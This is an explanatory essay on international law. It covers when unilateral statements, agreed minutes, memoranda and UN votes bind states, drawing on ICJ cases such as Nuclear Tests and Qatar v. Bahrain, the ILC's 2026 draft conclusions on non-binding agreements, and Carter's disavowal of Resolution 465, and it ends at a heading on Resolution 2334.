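The ICJ's reasoning in the *Nuclear Tests* cases did not depend on a bargain. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. While the cases were pending, French officials made a series of statements about the future of the tests.

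On 8 June 1974 the office of President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing announced that France would be able to move to underground tests. The French embassy in Wellington sent New Zealand a note two days later, and on 1 July the president wrote to New Zealand's prime minister. At a press conference on 25 July he said he had made it clear "that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last". The defence minister made statements on 16 August and 11 October. On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France could now continue its programme underground and had taken steps to do so from the following year.

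In December the Court held that these statements legally bound France to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The Court considered this to be what Australia and New Zealand had sought, so it closed both cases without deciding whether the earlier tests had been lawful.

The Court held that the president's statements, and those of ministers acting under his authority, "constitute a whole", and it did not ask which of them had created the obligation. Rodríguez Cedeño notes that they all expressed a single idea, although they took the form of a communiqué, letters, speeches and remarks to the press. The International Law Commission concludes that a state can bind itself through a series of declarations even if none of them would have bound it alone.

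This approach made it unnecessary to decide whether a defence minister could bind France by himself, because he was repeating and adding detail to a position the president had already taken. A leader who wants to repudiate a promise therefore cannot pick out the vaguest statement, or the one by the most junior speaker, and ignore the others. The approach can also help the state. If the defence minister had said in October that France might resume atmospheric tests if the underground ones failed, the statements together would have looked much less like a commitment.

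### Did France mean to bind itself?

France never said that it was accepting a legal obligation, and a serious objection to the ruling is that the Court invented one. Even Australia, which stood to benefit, did not think it had received a binding promise. Its counsel, Senator Lionel Murphy, told the Court in July 1974 that the French president's recent statement was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking". He argued that France had said tests would go underground without promising that none would take place in the atmosphere, and that it might even do both. The ruling also spared the Court from deciding whether atmospheric testing was lawful, which makes it easier to suspect that the judges found an undertaking to avoid that question.

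As Rodríguez Cedeño recounts, the American scholar Alfred Rubin studied Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal, which set out Egypt's obligations after it nationalised the canal. Rubin found no consensus among states that a public declaration creates an obligation just because the state making it intends it to. He thought that something more might be needed, such as a negotiation, a favourable reaction from other states or an existing obligation. Another scholar, Vladimir-Djuro Degan, drew the opposite conclusion from the same declaration, which he thought proved that a state may find it useful to take on far-reaching obligations alone instead of negotiating them.

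The Court answered the objection about France's intention by pointing to the circumstances. The French government had spoken publicly, to the world at large, and must have assumed that other states might rely on what it said. It knew that two of them were suing it over the tests. If it had not wanted to be bound, it could have said so. Murphy's argument is also weaker than it first appears, because he made it before the president's press conference and the statements that followed. Australia wanted a ruling that the tests were unlawful, so it had a reason to play down anything that might end the case without one.

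The objection may well be right about what French officials had in mind. It is weaker as a legal argument, because the Court asked what other governments could reasonably understand from France's statements. The harder problem is that Australia, the closest observer, had not understood them as binding. The judgment leaves the uncomfortable possibility that a government can bind itself with words that neither side considered binding at the time.

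The obligation covered only atmospheric tests. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the Court. The judges replied that the 1974 judgment rested on France's promise to stop atmospheric tests, which it had not resumed. France had never promised to stop underground tests, even though New Zealand's concern about radioactive contamination applied to them too.

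### Two promises that created no obligation

In 1986 the ICJ considered two other sets of statements and found no legal undertaking in either.

The International Court of Justice considered such a promise in Nicaragua's case against the United States. In July 1979, shortly before the Sandinista revolutionaries took power, their governing junta sent the Organization of American States (OAS) a plan to secure peace that referred to free elections and respect for human rights. The United States later accused Nicaragua of breaking these commitments. The Court accepted that a state may bind itself even on a domestic matter such as elections, but it regarded the junta's plan as a political pledge, made both to the OAS and to the people of Nicaragua, who were meant to be the first to benefit. The Court added that even if the pledge had been legally binding, the United States could not have insisted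 on performance, because Nicaragua had not made it directly to the United States.

The second case concerned the border between Mali and Burkina Faso, then called Upper Volta. Fighting had broken out there in late 1974, and a mediation commission of the Organization of African Unity took up the dispute. In April 1975 Mali's president, Moussa Traoré, told Agence France-Presse that his government would comply with the commission's decision even if it placed the frontier at Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this statement bound Mali to accept the commission's findings. Mali answered that the remark was the kind of joke people make at press conferences.

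The Court chamber agreed with Mali that the remark had no binding effect. The commission was a mediator and could not impose a decision. If the two states had wanted its conclusions to bind them, they would normally have made a formal agreement to accept them, and nothing had prevented them from doing so. In 1974, by contrast, France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so a declaration of its own was the practical way to commit itself.

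### What separates the cases

The presidents of France and Mali were both talking to journalists, so neither the speaker's rank nor the medium explains the different results. The firmness of the words alone does not explain them either, because Traoré's sentence, taken alone, was more categorical than anything Giscard d'Estaing said.

A better explanation is that Ihlen and the French government each described specific conduct that their own state controlled. Norway would not obstruct Denmark's claim, and France would stop one kind of test after one series. Traoré was talking about a decision that had not yet been made, and used an absurd example to show goodwill. The Nicaraguan junta set out a political programme, much of it too general for a court to tell whether Nicaragua had broken it.

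The setting also differed. Ihlen was answering a request from Denmark after considering it for eight days, and France was in effect responding to two lawsuits. In each case another state had a known interest in exactly what was promised, so the government making the promise could expect that state to take it seriously. Upper Volta had such an interest too, but Traoré was answering a reporter, and the two governments had an obvious way to make a binding arrangement if they wanted one. Having that option is not decisive by itself, because Denmark and Norway could also have signed an agreement in 1919, and the Permanent Court did not hold it against Denmark that they had not.

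The weight given to other states' reactions is the least predictable part of the test. In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but China made exceptions. Iran and Malaysia called for a negotiated, legally binding instrument instead, implying that they did not think they already had one. Rodríguez Cedeño concluded that the declarations were mainly political, and the International Law Commission thought that their content justified the scepticism. But Australia had been just as sceptical in 1974, and the ICJ still held France bound. Doubts among the states addressed seem to count most when the text already gives reason for them.

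### The same promise in two wordings

Suppose that Portugal's foreign minister tells a conference, "Portugal intends to be open with its neighbours about serious AI incidents." This almost certainly creates no obligation, even though she is speaking in public and holds one of the three offices, so nobody can question her authority. "Intends" describes a present plan, "open" does not specify what Portugal will disclose, and "serious" leaves Portugal to decide which incidents count. If Portugal kept quiet about an incident the following year, Spain could not identify when Portugal broke a promise.

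Now suppose Spain has asked Portugal for an assurance, and the minister replies in a published letter to the Spanish government: "From 1 January 2028, Portugal will notify Spain within 72 hours of learning that an AI system operated from Portugal has broken into a Spanish computer network." She names the addressee, the event, the deadline and the starting date. Like Ihlen, she is answering a request on a matter within her field. A court could well find that Portugal had bound itself, even though the letter never uses the word "legal" and Spain has promised nothing in return.

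A later prime minister could not escape the obligation by saying that the commitment was only a letter, though he might try to show that Portugal was entitled to withdraw it. The restrictive reading would still help him, because a court would be slow to extend the letter to situations it does not mention, such as attempted break-ins or a Portuguese company's system operated from servers in Ireland. If the minister had added a sentence saying that her letter described Portugal's policy and created no legal obligation, it would not have bound Portugal, however precise the rest of it was.

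## When is an agreed text a treaty and when only a political agreement?

A leader who cannot deny that his government agreed to a text may still claim that it is only a political agreement, which would create no obligations under the law of treaties. If the text is in fact a treaty, his statement does not end it. Governments often sign a text without settling whether it is a treaty, sometimes because nobody thought about the question and sometimes because they could not have agreed on the answer.

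A text's title does not settle whether it is a treaty. In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued a joint communiqué in Brussels saying that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. Neither prime minister signed or initialled it. Greece later relied on it to bring the case alone. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the Court said it knew of no rule that stops a joint communiqué from being a treaty, so it looked at the wording and the circumstances. It concluded that the prime ministers had not agreed to let either state sue without the other. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, by contrast, the Court found that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty, although many governments use that title for texts they do not regard as binding.

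### Signs in the text and around it

Treaty lawyers follow drafting conventions that help to show whether they meant a text to be binding. In British practice, the parties to a treaty "shall" do things and the treaty "enters into force", while the participants in a non-binding memorandum "will" do things and the memorandum "comes into effect". The International Law Commission, which is now drafting guidance on non-binding agreements, has adopted some of these conventions. Its drafting committee wrote "participants" instead of "parties", and said that states "adopt" such agreements instead of "concluding" them, to keep its work separate from treaty law (Fife 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*).

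Governments take the choice between "shall" and "should" seriously. On the last day of the 2015 Paris climate conference, the United States objected to a sentence stating that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, and the organisers changed the word to "should". The Paris Agreement was a treaty either way, but the change meant that this sentence imposed no duty.

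Still, wording varies between countries and languages, and the drafters are often not lawyers. In 2002 China and the members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, adopted a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. Ministers signed it, and it called the states "Parties" and used the word "undertake". The tribunal in the Philippines' case against China nevertheless held in 2015 that the declaration was a political document, partly because the negotiating states had described it as one.

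A text's final clauses, which cover ratification, entry into force, amendment, withdrawal and disputes, are usually better evidence of whether it is binding than its verbs are. A requirement to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal makes little sense in a text that nobody has to obey. Start and end dates are weaker evidence, because a non-binding programme may well have them too.

Registration is only limited evidence that a text is a treaty. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, but one state can do this alone, and the Secretariat does not decide whether the text is a treaty. Registration therefore shows mainly what the registering state thought, or wanted others to think. It is stronger evidence if the other state learns of it and does not object, as in Somalia's case.

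Courts also look at the circumstances, such as who signed, what the delegations had told each other beforehand and whether either government sent the text to its parliament. They consider later conduct too, including whether officials relied on the text when it would have helped them.

### The minutes that bound Bahrain

Qatar and Bahrain had long disputed the Hawar Islands, some shoals and their maritime boundary, and the king of Saudi Arabia was mediating. In an exchange of letters in December 1987, both accepted his proposal to send the dispute to the ICJ. For the next three years, they could not agree on the question to put to the court.

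Qatar and Bahrain took the matter up again in December 1990, at a summit of Gulf states in Doha. On 25 December their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed minutes reaffirming what the two states had previously agreed. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could go to the Court with a question that Bahrain had drafted and Qatar now accepted. Qatar filed a case on its own in July 1991.

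Bahrain replied that the minutes only recorded negotiations. Its foreign minister stated in May 1992 that he had never thought he was committing Bahrain to a legally binding agreement. He said that under Bahrain's constitution, a treaty on the state's territory could take effect only after the legislature enacted it as law. He had been willing to sign only a "statement recording a political understanding".

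In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ held that minutes signed by the ministers of Bahrain and Qatar were an international agreement. The minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some of which were to apply immediately, and did not simply summarise the discussion. The Court did not think it necessary to consider what either minister had intended. Having signed such a text, Bahrain's minister could not later say that he had meant only a political understanding.

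Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before registering the minutes with the UN, had not filed them with the Arab League and had not followed its own constitutional procedure for treaties. The Court did not accept that this conduct showed Qatar had regarded the minutes as non-binding, and it noted that late registration does not affect an agreement's validity.

Bahrain's minister could have protected his country in Doha by adding a sentence to the minutes saying that they created no legal obligation, or by making them subject to approval at home. He did not give his explanation until ten months after Qatar had sued. The ruling is therefore less harsh than it can seem on a minister who signs minutes at the end of a summit. The decision did not settle whether Qatar could sue alone. In 1995 the judges held, by ten votes to five, that it could. Bahrain kept the Hawar Islands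 in the final judgment of 2001.

### Minutes that settled nothing

In November 1974 delegations from Bangladesh and Burma, now Myanmar, signed "agreed minutes" that described a line between their territorial seas. Bangladesh later argued that this line was binding. In *Bangladesh/Myanmar* (2012), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea cited the Bahrain case and accepted that minutes can be a treaty, but held that the 1974 minutes were not one.

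The wording of the minutes was conditional, because the delegations had noted that the line would form part of a comprehensive treaty on the whole maritime boundary. The two countries never concluded that treaty. The circumstances also suggested that the minutes were not a treaty, because Burma had said from the start that it did not want a separate agreement on the territorial sea. Burma's signatory, a naval officer who headed its delegation, had no full powers. Neither state put the minutes through its constitutional procedure for treaties.

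Bangladesh also claimed that both countries had respected the line for more than thirty years, and it produced sworn statements from fishermen and naval officers. The tribunal found this evidence too weak to prove an agreement.

In the Bahrain case, the ministers in Doha had agreed on a step that needed no further agreement, while the 1974 delegations had agreed on one part of a treaty still to be negotiated. This is probably the most important difference between the cases. The signatories' rank also supports treating only the Doha minutes as binding, since foreign ministers signed them and heads of delegation signed the 1974 minutes. The rulings are harder to reconcile on domestic procedure, because the tribunal treated the states' failure to follow it as a sign that they did not mean to be bound, while the ICJ had refused to draw that conclusion about Qatar. A leader can therefore cite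 the lack of parliamentary approval as evidence that a document was not meant to be binding, but it is unlikely to outweigh clear commitments in the text.

### A convention that was not a treaty

A document called a "convention" is not always a treaty, though minutes can be one. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea dispute several small islands and their land and sea borders. Gabon relied on a "Convention" that it said the two presidents had signed at Bata, in Equatorial Guinea, on 12 September 1974. Neither state could produce the original, and Gabon offered photocopies. Gabon had first presented the document to Equatorial Guinea in 2003 and registered it with the UN in 2004, over Equatorial Guinea's protest.

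The ICJ held in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea* (2025) that the disputed document was not a treaty with the force of law between the two states. The document ended with a note that the presidents would have certain articles redrafted, which suggests that they did not regard the text as final. The two governments also behaved as though they had no boundary treaty in the decades that followed. They kept negotiating about the border, and Gabon did not mention the document when it would have been natural to.

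Gabon could not show that the two presidents had finished making an agreement. Its problem was not that the text was vague or political in tone, since a document that fixes a border has a clearly legal subject. Some members of the International Law Commission have therefore warned against applying the judgment too widely. Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the members from New Zealand, Brazil and Norway pointed out that the case was mainly about the difference between a treaty and a draft treaty. Two governments can also complete a text, sign it and carry it out faithfully without either of them meaning it to be law.

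### Intention or text?

Lawyers disagree about what these signs are meant to prove. On one view, states are free to decide whether to be legally bound, so a court must find out what they intended. On the other, a text that contains commitments binds the states that agreed to it, whatever they intended.

The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty does not mention intention. Its drafters considered including it, but decided in 1966 that the words "governed by international law" already covered the point. The ICJ's language on intention has varied. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), it declined to examine the intentions of the two foreign ministers. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), it said that a joint declaration signed by the presidents of Bolivia and Chile in 1975 could be a treaty if the two states had expressed an intention to be bound or if such an intention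 could otherwise be inferred. It found the declaration's language political and held that Chile had taken on no obligation to negotiate.

The two views are closer than they sound, since a court that looks for intention has to infer it from the text and from what the governments did. Neither view gives weight to a private reservation. They could lead to different results if both governments' records from the time showed that they regarded a text full of "shall" as purely political. There would then be no treaty on the intention view, but there would be one on a strict reading of the text, which would be an odd result if neither government had thought so. The Bahrain judgment does not resolve that case, because Qatar did not share the Bahraini minister's understanding.

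### The texts the Commission has adopted

The International Law Commission added non-binding agreements to its programme in 2023 and appointed Mathias Forteau, a French law professor, as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. A UN funding shortage cut the Commission's 2025 session short, which delayed the proposals in his *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau 2025) by a year. His third report, in February 2026, took account of the Gabon judgment.

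The International Law Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026, the same day its drafting committee presented them (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). The Commission can still change them.

Draft conclusion 3 limits the project to written agreements between states, between international organisations or between the two. Such an agreement is non-binding if it, "as such, does not create any rights or obligations" or have other binding effects under international law. The project also covers agreements that ministries, cities and regions make with foreign counterparts.

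Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is binding "depends on the intention of the participants thereto". They may state that intention expressly. If they have not, it can be established from indicators that the Commission has yet to list, and "[t]hese elements are assessed as a whole". The assessment is made "on a case-by-case basis", so a government cannot assume that a new memorandum is non-binding just because its earlier ones were.

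Careful governments now add a clause to such texts expressly indicating that the agreement is not legally binding. Under draft conclusion 5, such a clause is "normally sufficient to identify the intention of the participants". Forteau had originally proposed "sufficient", without "normally".

The word "normally" matters when the rest of the text contradicts the clause. Suppose two governments sign a memorandum on sharing satellite data. One paragraph states that the memorandum creates no legal obligations, and another allows either side to take a dispute about it to the ICJ. The second makes little sense if the first is true. A court could conclude that the governments did mean to be bound, or that somebody had copied the dispute clause from an old treaty without thinking. Fife, who chairs the drafting committee, lists this combination among the practical difficulties the committee discussed.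 If the text has no such contradiction, a leader who relies on the non-binding clause should almost always succeed.

Draft conclusion 4 has a weakness that a leader might exploit. The drafting committee changed "any intention" to "an intention" to show that it meant a single intention shared by all participants. Without a shared intention to be bound, the agreement is not binding. A literal reading would have helped Bahrain, whose minister said he had never intended to be bound. The Commission probably does not want to reverse the 1994 judgment, and the wording causes no difficulty if "intention" means what the participants showed outwardly, but the draft conclusions do not say so. Fife reports that the commentary will address texts that one participant regards as binding and another does not.

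### Where the members disagree

The Commission's members disagreed about the effect of a clause saying that an agreement is non-binding. Some wanted the clause to create a presumption that the agreement is not a treaty, so that whoever argued the opposite would have to prove it. Others rejected any presumption, because it would prevent a court from weighing all the evidence together and might let states write binding commitments and then disclaim them in one line. The members agreed that the absence of such a clause does not by itself make a text a treaty.

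The Argentine member, Oyarzábal (2026), preferred the stronger rule. He argued in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* that there is no reason to doubt an intention the parties have put in writing, and that a qualifying adverb would undermine it. His position gives governments more certainty about whether a text is legally binding when they sign it. The majority's wording protects a partner that relied on detailed obligations and overlooked a line of boilerplate. The two positions rarely differ in practice, because few texts contain a real contradiction.

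They also differ over whether a non-binding memorandum becomes a treaty if two governments carry it out for fifteen years and come to speak of it as law. Oyarzábal doubts it. He thinks the governments may have taken on a new obligation with the same content, but that the memorandum itself remains non-binding. He also fears that, under the opposite rule, governments could avoid seeking parliamentary approval by signing a non-binding text and letting practice turn it into a treaty. Other members spoke of intent that evolves over time. A leader who wants to leave such an arrangement would have to deal with both possibilities, because proving that the memorandum was political would not help much if years of practice had created a separate duty.

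Oyarzábal also pointed out that ministries often sign non-binding agreements on their own behalf, sometimes without the foreign ministry's knowledge, and he objected to treating all of these as agreements of the state. If a health ministry promises its counterpart abroad to exchange laboratory data, a later prime minister may truthfully say that he has never heard of the arrangement. If the arrangement is non-binding, its legal status does not depend on whether he knew about it.

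The drafting committee left the indicators for 2027, although practitioners probably need them more than anything else in the project. Oyarzábal complained about the slow pace and asked for a list in 2026. He also opposed sorting the indicators under the three headings the ICJ used in the Gabon case, namely the terms of the agreement, its context and later practice. The special rapporteur also doubted that three headings would cover everything relevant.

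### What states want from the project

About fifty delegations spoke about the topic in October 2024 in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee. According to Forteau's summary, most welcomed the work because such agreements are becoming more common, but they did not want the Commission to create rules that would make the agreements less flexible. Nineteen states preferred draft conclusions, and four preferred guidelines. Israel wanted neither and asked for a simple report. Türkiye raised the possibility of a list of terms or model clauses, which Malaysia opposed, arguing that standard wording would reduce states' flexibility.

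States commented on Forteau's six original proposals in autumn 2025, before the Commission had debated them. States usually comment afterwards. Their remarks contributed to the change from "sufficient" to "normally sufficient". The UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee held four meetings on the Commission's work between 26 and 28 October 2026, after the Commission had finished its 2026 report, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

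Malaysia's concern is understandable, because a government may want a text whose status is unclear so that each side can tell its own public what it wants to hear. But that ambiguity also allows a later leader to deny that anything was ever promised, and the other state to go to court in response, as Qatar did.

### How common non-binding texts are

The best figures on non-binding agreements come from the United States. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), the American law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway assembled two databases that together contain more than three thousand such agreements between the US government and foreign counterparts. Some are joint statements and communiqués, and the rest are more formal documents such as memoranda.

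The real total must be higher, because for decades the US government kept no central record of these texts and had to report only binding agreements to Congress. A law passed in December 2022 now requires it to report the more significant ones. The figures do not show how often other governments use such texts, because they cover only the United States, where an unusually difficult approval procedure gives presidents a particular reason to avoid treaties.

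Non-binding texts appeal to governments because they usually need no vote in parliament, officials can amend them with an exchange of emails, and they can stay confidential. Their weakness is that the next president can easily drop them.

### What a non-binding text can still do

Even if a leader establishes that a text is only political, the text may still have some legal effects. The words "as such" in draft conclusion 3 allow for effects that arise through another rule.

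A non-binding statement can still have legal effect, most clearly in treaty interpretation. Suppose a treaty obliges two states to give each other "prompt" warning of floods, and their water ministers later agree in a non-binding statement that "prompt" means within six hours. A court may use that statement to interpret the treaty. A new government that disowned the statement would still be bound by the treaty and would have to argue that "prompt" means something else.

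Non-binding texts can also contribute to customary law if states follow them widely and come to regard the practice as legally required. They often serve as a first step towards a treaty. A non-binding text may restate duties that already bind its participants under other rules, and repudiating the text leaves those duties in place. Such a text may also have effects in domestic law.

Some texts mix binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova describes two codes of conduct on maritime security, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code. Each states that it is not legally binding except for one provision, which covers mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code and consultations in the Jeddah Amendment. The special rapporteur had written that one binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty. When members raised these examples, he said the commentary would deal with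 such exceptions. A leader who wants to repudiate such a text would be safer to assume that the one provision binds.

Members were more cautious about good faith and about estoppel, which protects a state that has relied on what another said or did. Some found it paradoxical that a non-binding agreement could have legal consequences. If a non-binding promise became enforceable whenever the other side had relied on it, choosing to keep it non-binding would have little effect. Yet governments sign these texts so that others will adjust their plans. Oyarzábal, who had earlier promoted such agreements, conceded in May 2026 that they could have legal effects. He still wanted the Commission to describe the possible effects only in general terms and to keep to established law.

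## What does a vote or an abstention commit a state to?

Governments also commit themselves, or seem to, by voting in international bodies, and leaders sometimes disown these votes. The legal effect of a vote depends on the body's rules. If members have agreed that the body's decisions bind them, a decision binds even those that voted against it. If the body can only make recommendations, a state that votes for one usually takes on no duty to follow it.

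The effect of an abstention varies even more. Abstaining lets a decision pass in some bodies and helps to block it in others.

| Body | What a decision needs | What an abstention does |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, on matters of substance | Nine of 15 votes in favour, and no permanent member against | Does not block the decision, but does not count towards the nine |
| UN General Assembly | A majority of those voting for or against, or two-thirds on important questions | Leaves the result to the other members |
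| Council of the European Union, for most legislation | At least 15 of 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population | Has the same effect as a vote against |
| A conference that decides by consensus | No formal objection | There is no vote, and a silent state lets the text pass |

### Security Council decisions

The UN Charter requires substantive Security Council decisions to have "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Read literally, this lets a permanent member block a decision by abstaining. South Africa relied on that reading in the case that led to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion. South Africa was still governing Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate to do so, and the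 Council had asked the Court what legal consequences followed. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it.

The Court rejected the argument. Council members had long accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not prevent a resolution from passing, and a permanent member that wants to block one only has to vote against it. The Court also said that a resolution is presumed valid if the UN body followed its own procedure and its president declared the resolution adopted, so a leader who disputes his delegate's vote has to overcome that presumption.

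Under article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Court held that this duty extends to "those members of the Security Council which voted against it" and to members with no seat on the Council. It reasoned that the Council would otherwise lose its essential powers. A state's duty to carry out a decision therefore does not depend on how its delegate voted.

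Not every sentence in a Council resolution is a binding decision. The International Court of Justice said that whether a sentence is binding depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked. It also held that binding decisions are not confined to enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force. Britain, for one, did not accept that part of the opinion, and governments still argue about it. In March 2024 the United States abstained on Resolution 2728, in which the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. The American ambassador called the resolution non-binding, and the Chinese ambassador replied that Council resolutions are binding. The American abstention did not affect whether the demand was binding. If it was, it bound the United States as much as the 14 members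 that voted for it.

### Recommendations, treaty texts and silence

The General Assembly can bind members on some internal matters, above all the UN budget, to which they must contribute however they voted. On most other subjects it can only recommend, even when it adopts a resolution sent by one of its committees, such as the one on AI that a UN committee voted on in November 2026. A leader who dislikes such a resolution need not prove that his delegate lacked authority, because his state can decline to follow it either way.

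Voting to adopt a treaty's text does not make a state a party to the treaty. In July 2017 Sweden voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Sweden broke no obligation when its foreign minister announced two years later that it would not sign the treaty for the time being.

Many conferences adopt texts by consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. Some bodies do the same in writing by circulating a draft that passes unless a member objects before a deadline. A state that says nothing has allowed the text to pass and will struggle to claim later that the body never adopted it. But consensus does not give a text more legal force than the body could have given it by a vote.

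A state that can accept most of a text may let it pass and formally dissociate itself from one paragraph. An outright objection usually, but not always, prevents consensus. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared the main decisions adopted while Bolivia was still objecting, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. The other governments treated the decisions as valid.

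### When votes count as evidence of custom

Votes can still matter in a body that only makes recommendations, because they may help show that a rule of customary law exists. Under the conclusions on custom that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can provide evidence of one. Custom requires that states accept the rule as law, and their votes and statements on the resolution may show whether they do.

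The ICJ has used votes as evidence both for and against the existence of a customary rule. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, it treated states' consent to a 1970 General Assembly declaration as evidence that they accepted the ban on the use of force as law. In 1996 it considered a series of Assembly resolutions that called the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Many states had voted against them or abstained, and the Court concluded that the resolutions did not prove a customary ban.

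Silence is weaker evidence than a vote. According to the Commission, a failure to react over time may show that a state accepts a practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. For example, a small delegation that let forty resolutions pass in one afternoon has not necessarily accepted the legal claims in each.

A leader who disowns a vote can weaken it as evidence of what his state regards as law, but escaping a customary rule that already exists is much harder. The Commission accepts that a state can remain outside a rule if it objected while the rule was forming. The objection must be clear, known to other states and persistent, so a single statement after years of votes in favour would not be enough.

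### What an explanation of vote can do

A delegate can limit what others may infer from her vote by explaining it on the record. The United States did this in November 2026, when the General Assembly's human rights committee considered its annual resolution on North Korea. The committee had adopted the resolution without a vote for ten years. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. forces first vote in a decade on North Korea human rights* (2026), the United States asked for all references to the International Criminal Court to be removed. When the request failed, it called for a vote and abstained. The resolution passed by 95 votes to 14, with 58 abstentions.

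The American representative, Dan Negrea, said that the abstention did not change Washington's view of North Korea's human rights record. Without that explanation, other states might have thought that the United States no longer objected to the abuses, or that it wanted an easier start to talks with Kim Jong-un. The Korea JoongAng Daily raised the second possibility anyway. Legally, the explanation makes the abstention poor evidence either that the United States has softened its view of the abuses or that it supports a referral to the court. The full Assembly also votes on its committees' resolutions later in the session, so a government that regrets its committee vote can vote differently then.

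Delegates also use explanations to record how they understand disputed words. Mint reports that after abstaining on a resolution about violence against women, the United States said that it read "gender" as referring only to males and females and that there is no international right to abortion. This made it harder to argue later that the United States had accepted a broader meaning, though it did not change the resolution for anyone else.

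An explanation of vote is less useful against a binding decision. Unlike a state that joins a treaty with a reservation, a Security Council member cannot exempt itself from a decision by explaining its vote. The ICJ accepted in its 2010 Kosovo opinion that what Council members say when they adopt a resolution may help to interpret it, so an explanation might support a narrower reading of an unclear paragraph. The explanation is also more credible than a leader's later account, because the delegate gives it before anyone knows what trouble the vote will cause.

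### Carter and Resolution 465

On 1 March 1980 the Security Council voted 15–0 for Resolution 465, which condemned Israeli settlements in the territories Israel had occupied since 1967, including Jerusalem. Two days later President Jimmy Carter announced that the American vote had been a mistake.

The U.S. State Department's *345. Editorial Note*, part of its published record of American diplomacy, describes how the United States came to support the resolution. On 28 February, Carter's senior advisers decided that the United States would abstain. The next morning, Carter and his team decided to vote for the text if certain wording was removed, especially the references to Jerusalem. That afternoon, the American ambassador to the UN, Donald McHenry, told his Tunisian and Jordanian colleagues that the United States could support the resolution if they removed a paragraph on Jerusalem and its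 holy places, which they did. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then told the national security adviser that the text was satisfactory.

On the morning of the vote, Vance's department also told McHenry to press the other delegations to delete a call on Israel to dismantle existing settlements. They refused but offered to reword it. McHenry thought their versions were worse, so he kept the original wording, voted for the resolution and commented on the provision in his statement. Carter's staff later showed him the adopted text, which still mentioned Jerusalem six times.

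Carter said in *Israeli Settlements and the Status of Jerusalem* that he had approved the vote on the understanding "that all references to Jerusalem would be deleted". He said the failure to communicate this led the United States to vote in favour instead of abstaining. Vance took responsibility for it, according to The Detroit Jewish News' *An Error Admitted by Carter Called 'Honest Mistake'*.

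Carter did not claim that McHenry lacked authority. McHenry was the accredited representative and had voted after speaking to the State Department. The confusion arose inside the American government, where the other Council members could not see it. The Tunisian and Jordanian ambassadors had made the change that McHenry asked for in return for his vote. In treaty law a state can sometimes invalidate its consent because of an error, but not if it contributed to the error. Even if a similar rule applied to votes, it would hardly have helped Carter.

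The abstention Carter said he had wanted would also not have changed the result. The Council would still have adopted the resolution, by 14 votes to none, because a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, as the Namibia opinion had made clear nine years earlier. Only a US vote against it could have stopped it, and Carter did not say he had meant to cast one.

Jack Spitzer, an American Jewish leader, demanded that the United States "formally disassociate itself from the resolution" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Anger Among Jewish Leaders Continues*). McHenry said that his government would not try to change its vote because "there are no provisions in the Security Council" for doing so (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *McHenry Says the U.S. Will Not Initiate a Move*). *UN resolution*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that the text would stay on the record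 even if the United States took the unprecedented step of having its vote registered as an abstention.

The disavowal did have diplomatic value. Carter sent his statement to the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, who replied that he accepted the explanation without reservation. But on 12 March the chairman of a UN committee on Palestinian rights wrote to the Council criticising Carter's remarks on Jerusalem, and still described the resolution as one that the Council had "just adopted unanimously" (United Nations, *Letter dated 12 March 1980 from the Chairman of the Committee*, 1980).

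Carter's administration was more careful with the next texts. In May, according to the U.S. State Department's *367. Editorial Note*, Carter personally approved an abstention on a draft that no longer referred to Resolution 465. On 30 June, the Council adopted Resolution 476 on the status of Jerusalem by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining, according to the Center for Israel Education. But the Council reaffirmed Resolution 465 in that text. The ICJ also cited Resolution 465 in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank.

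### Trump and Resolution 2334

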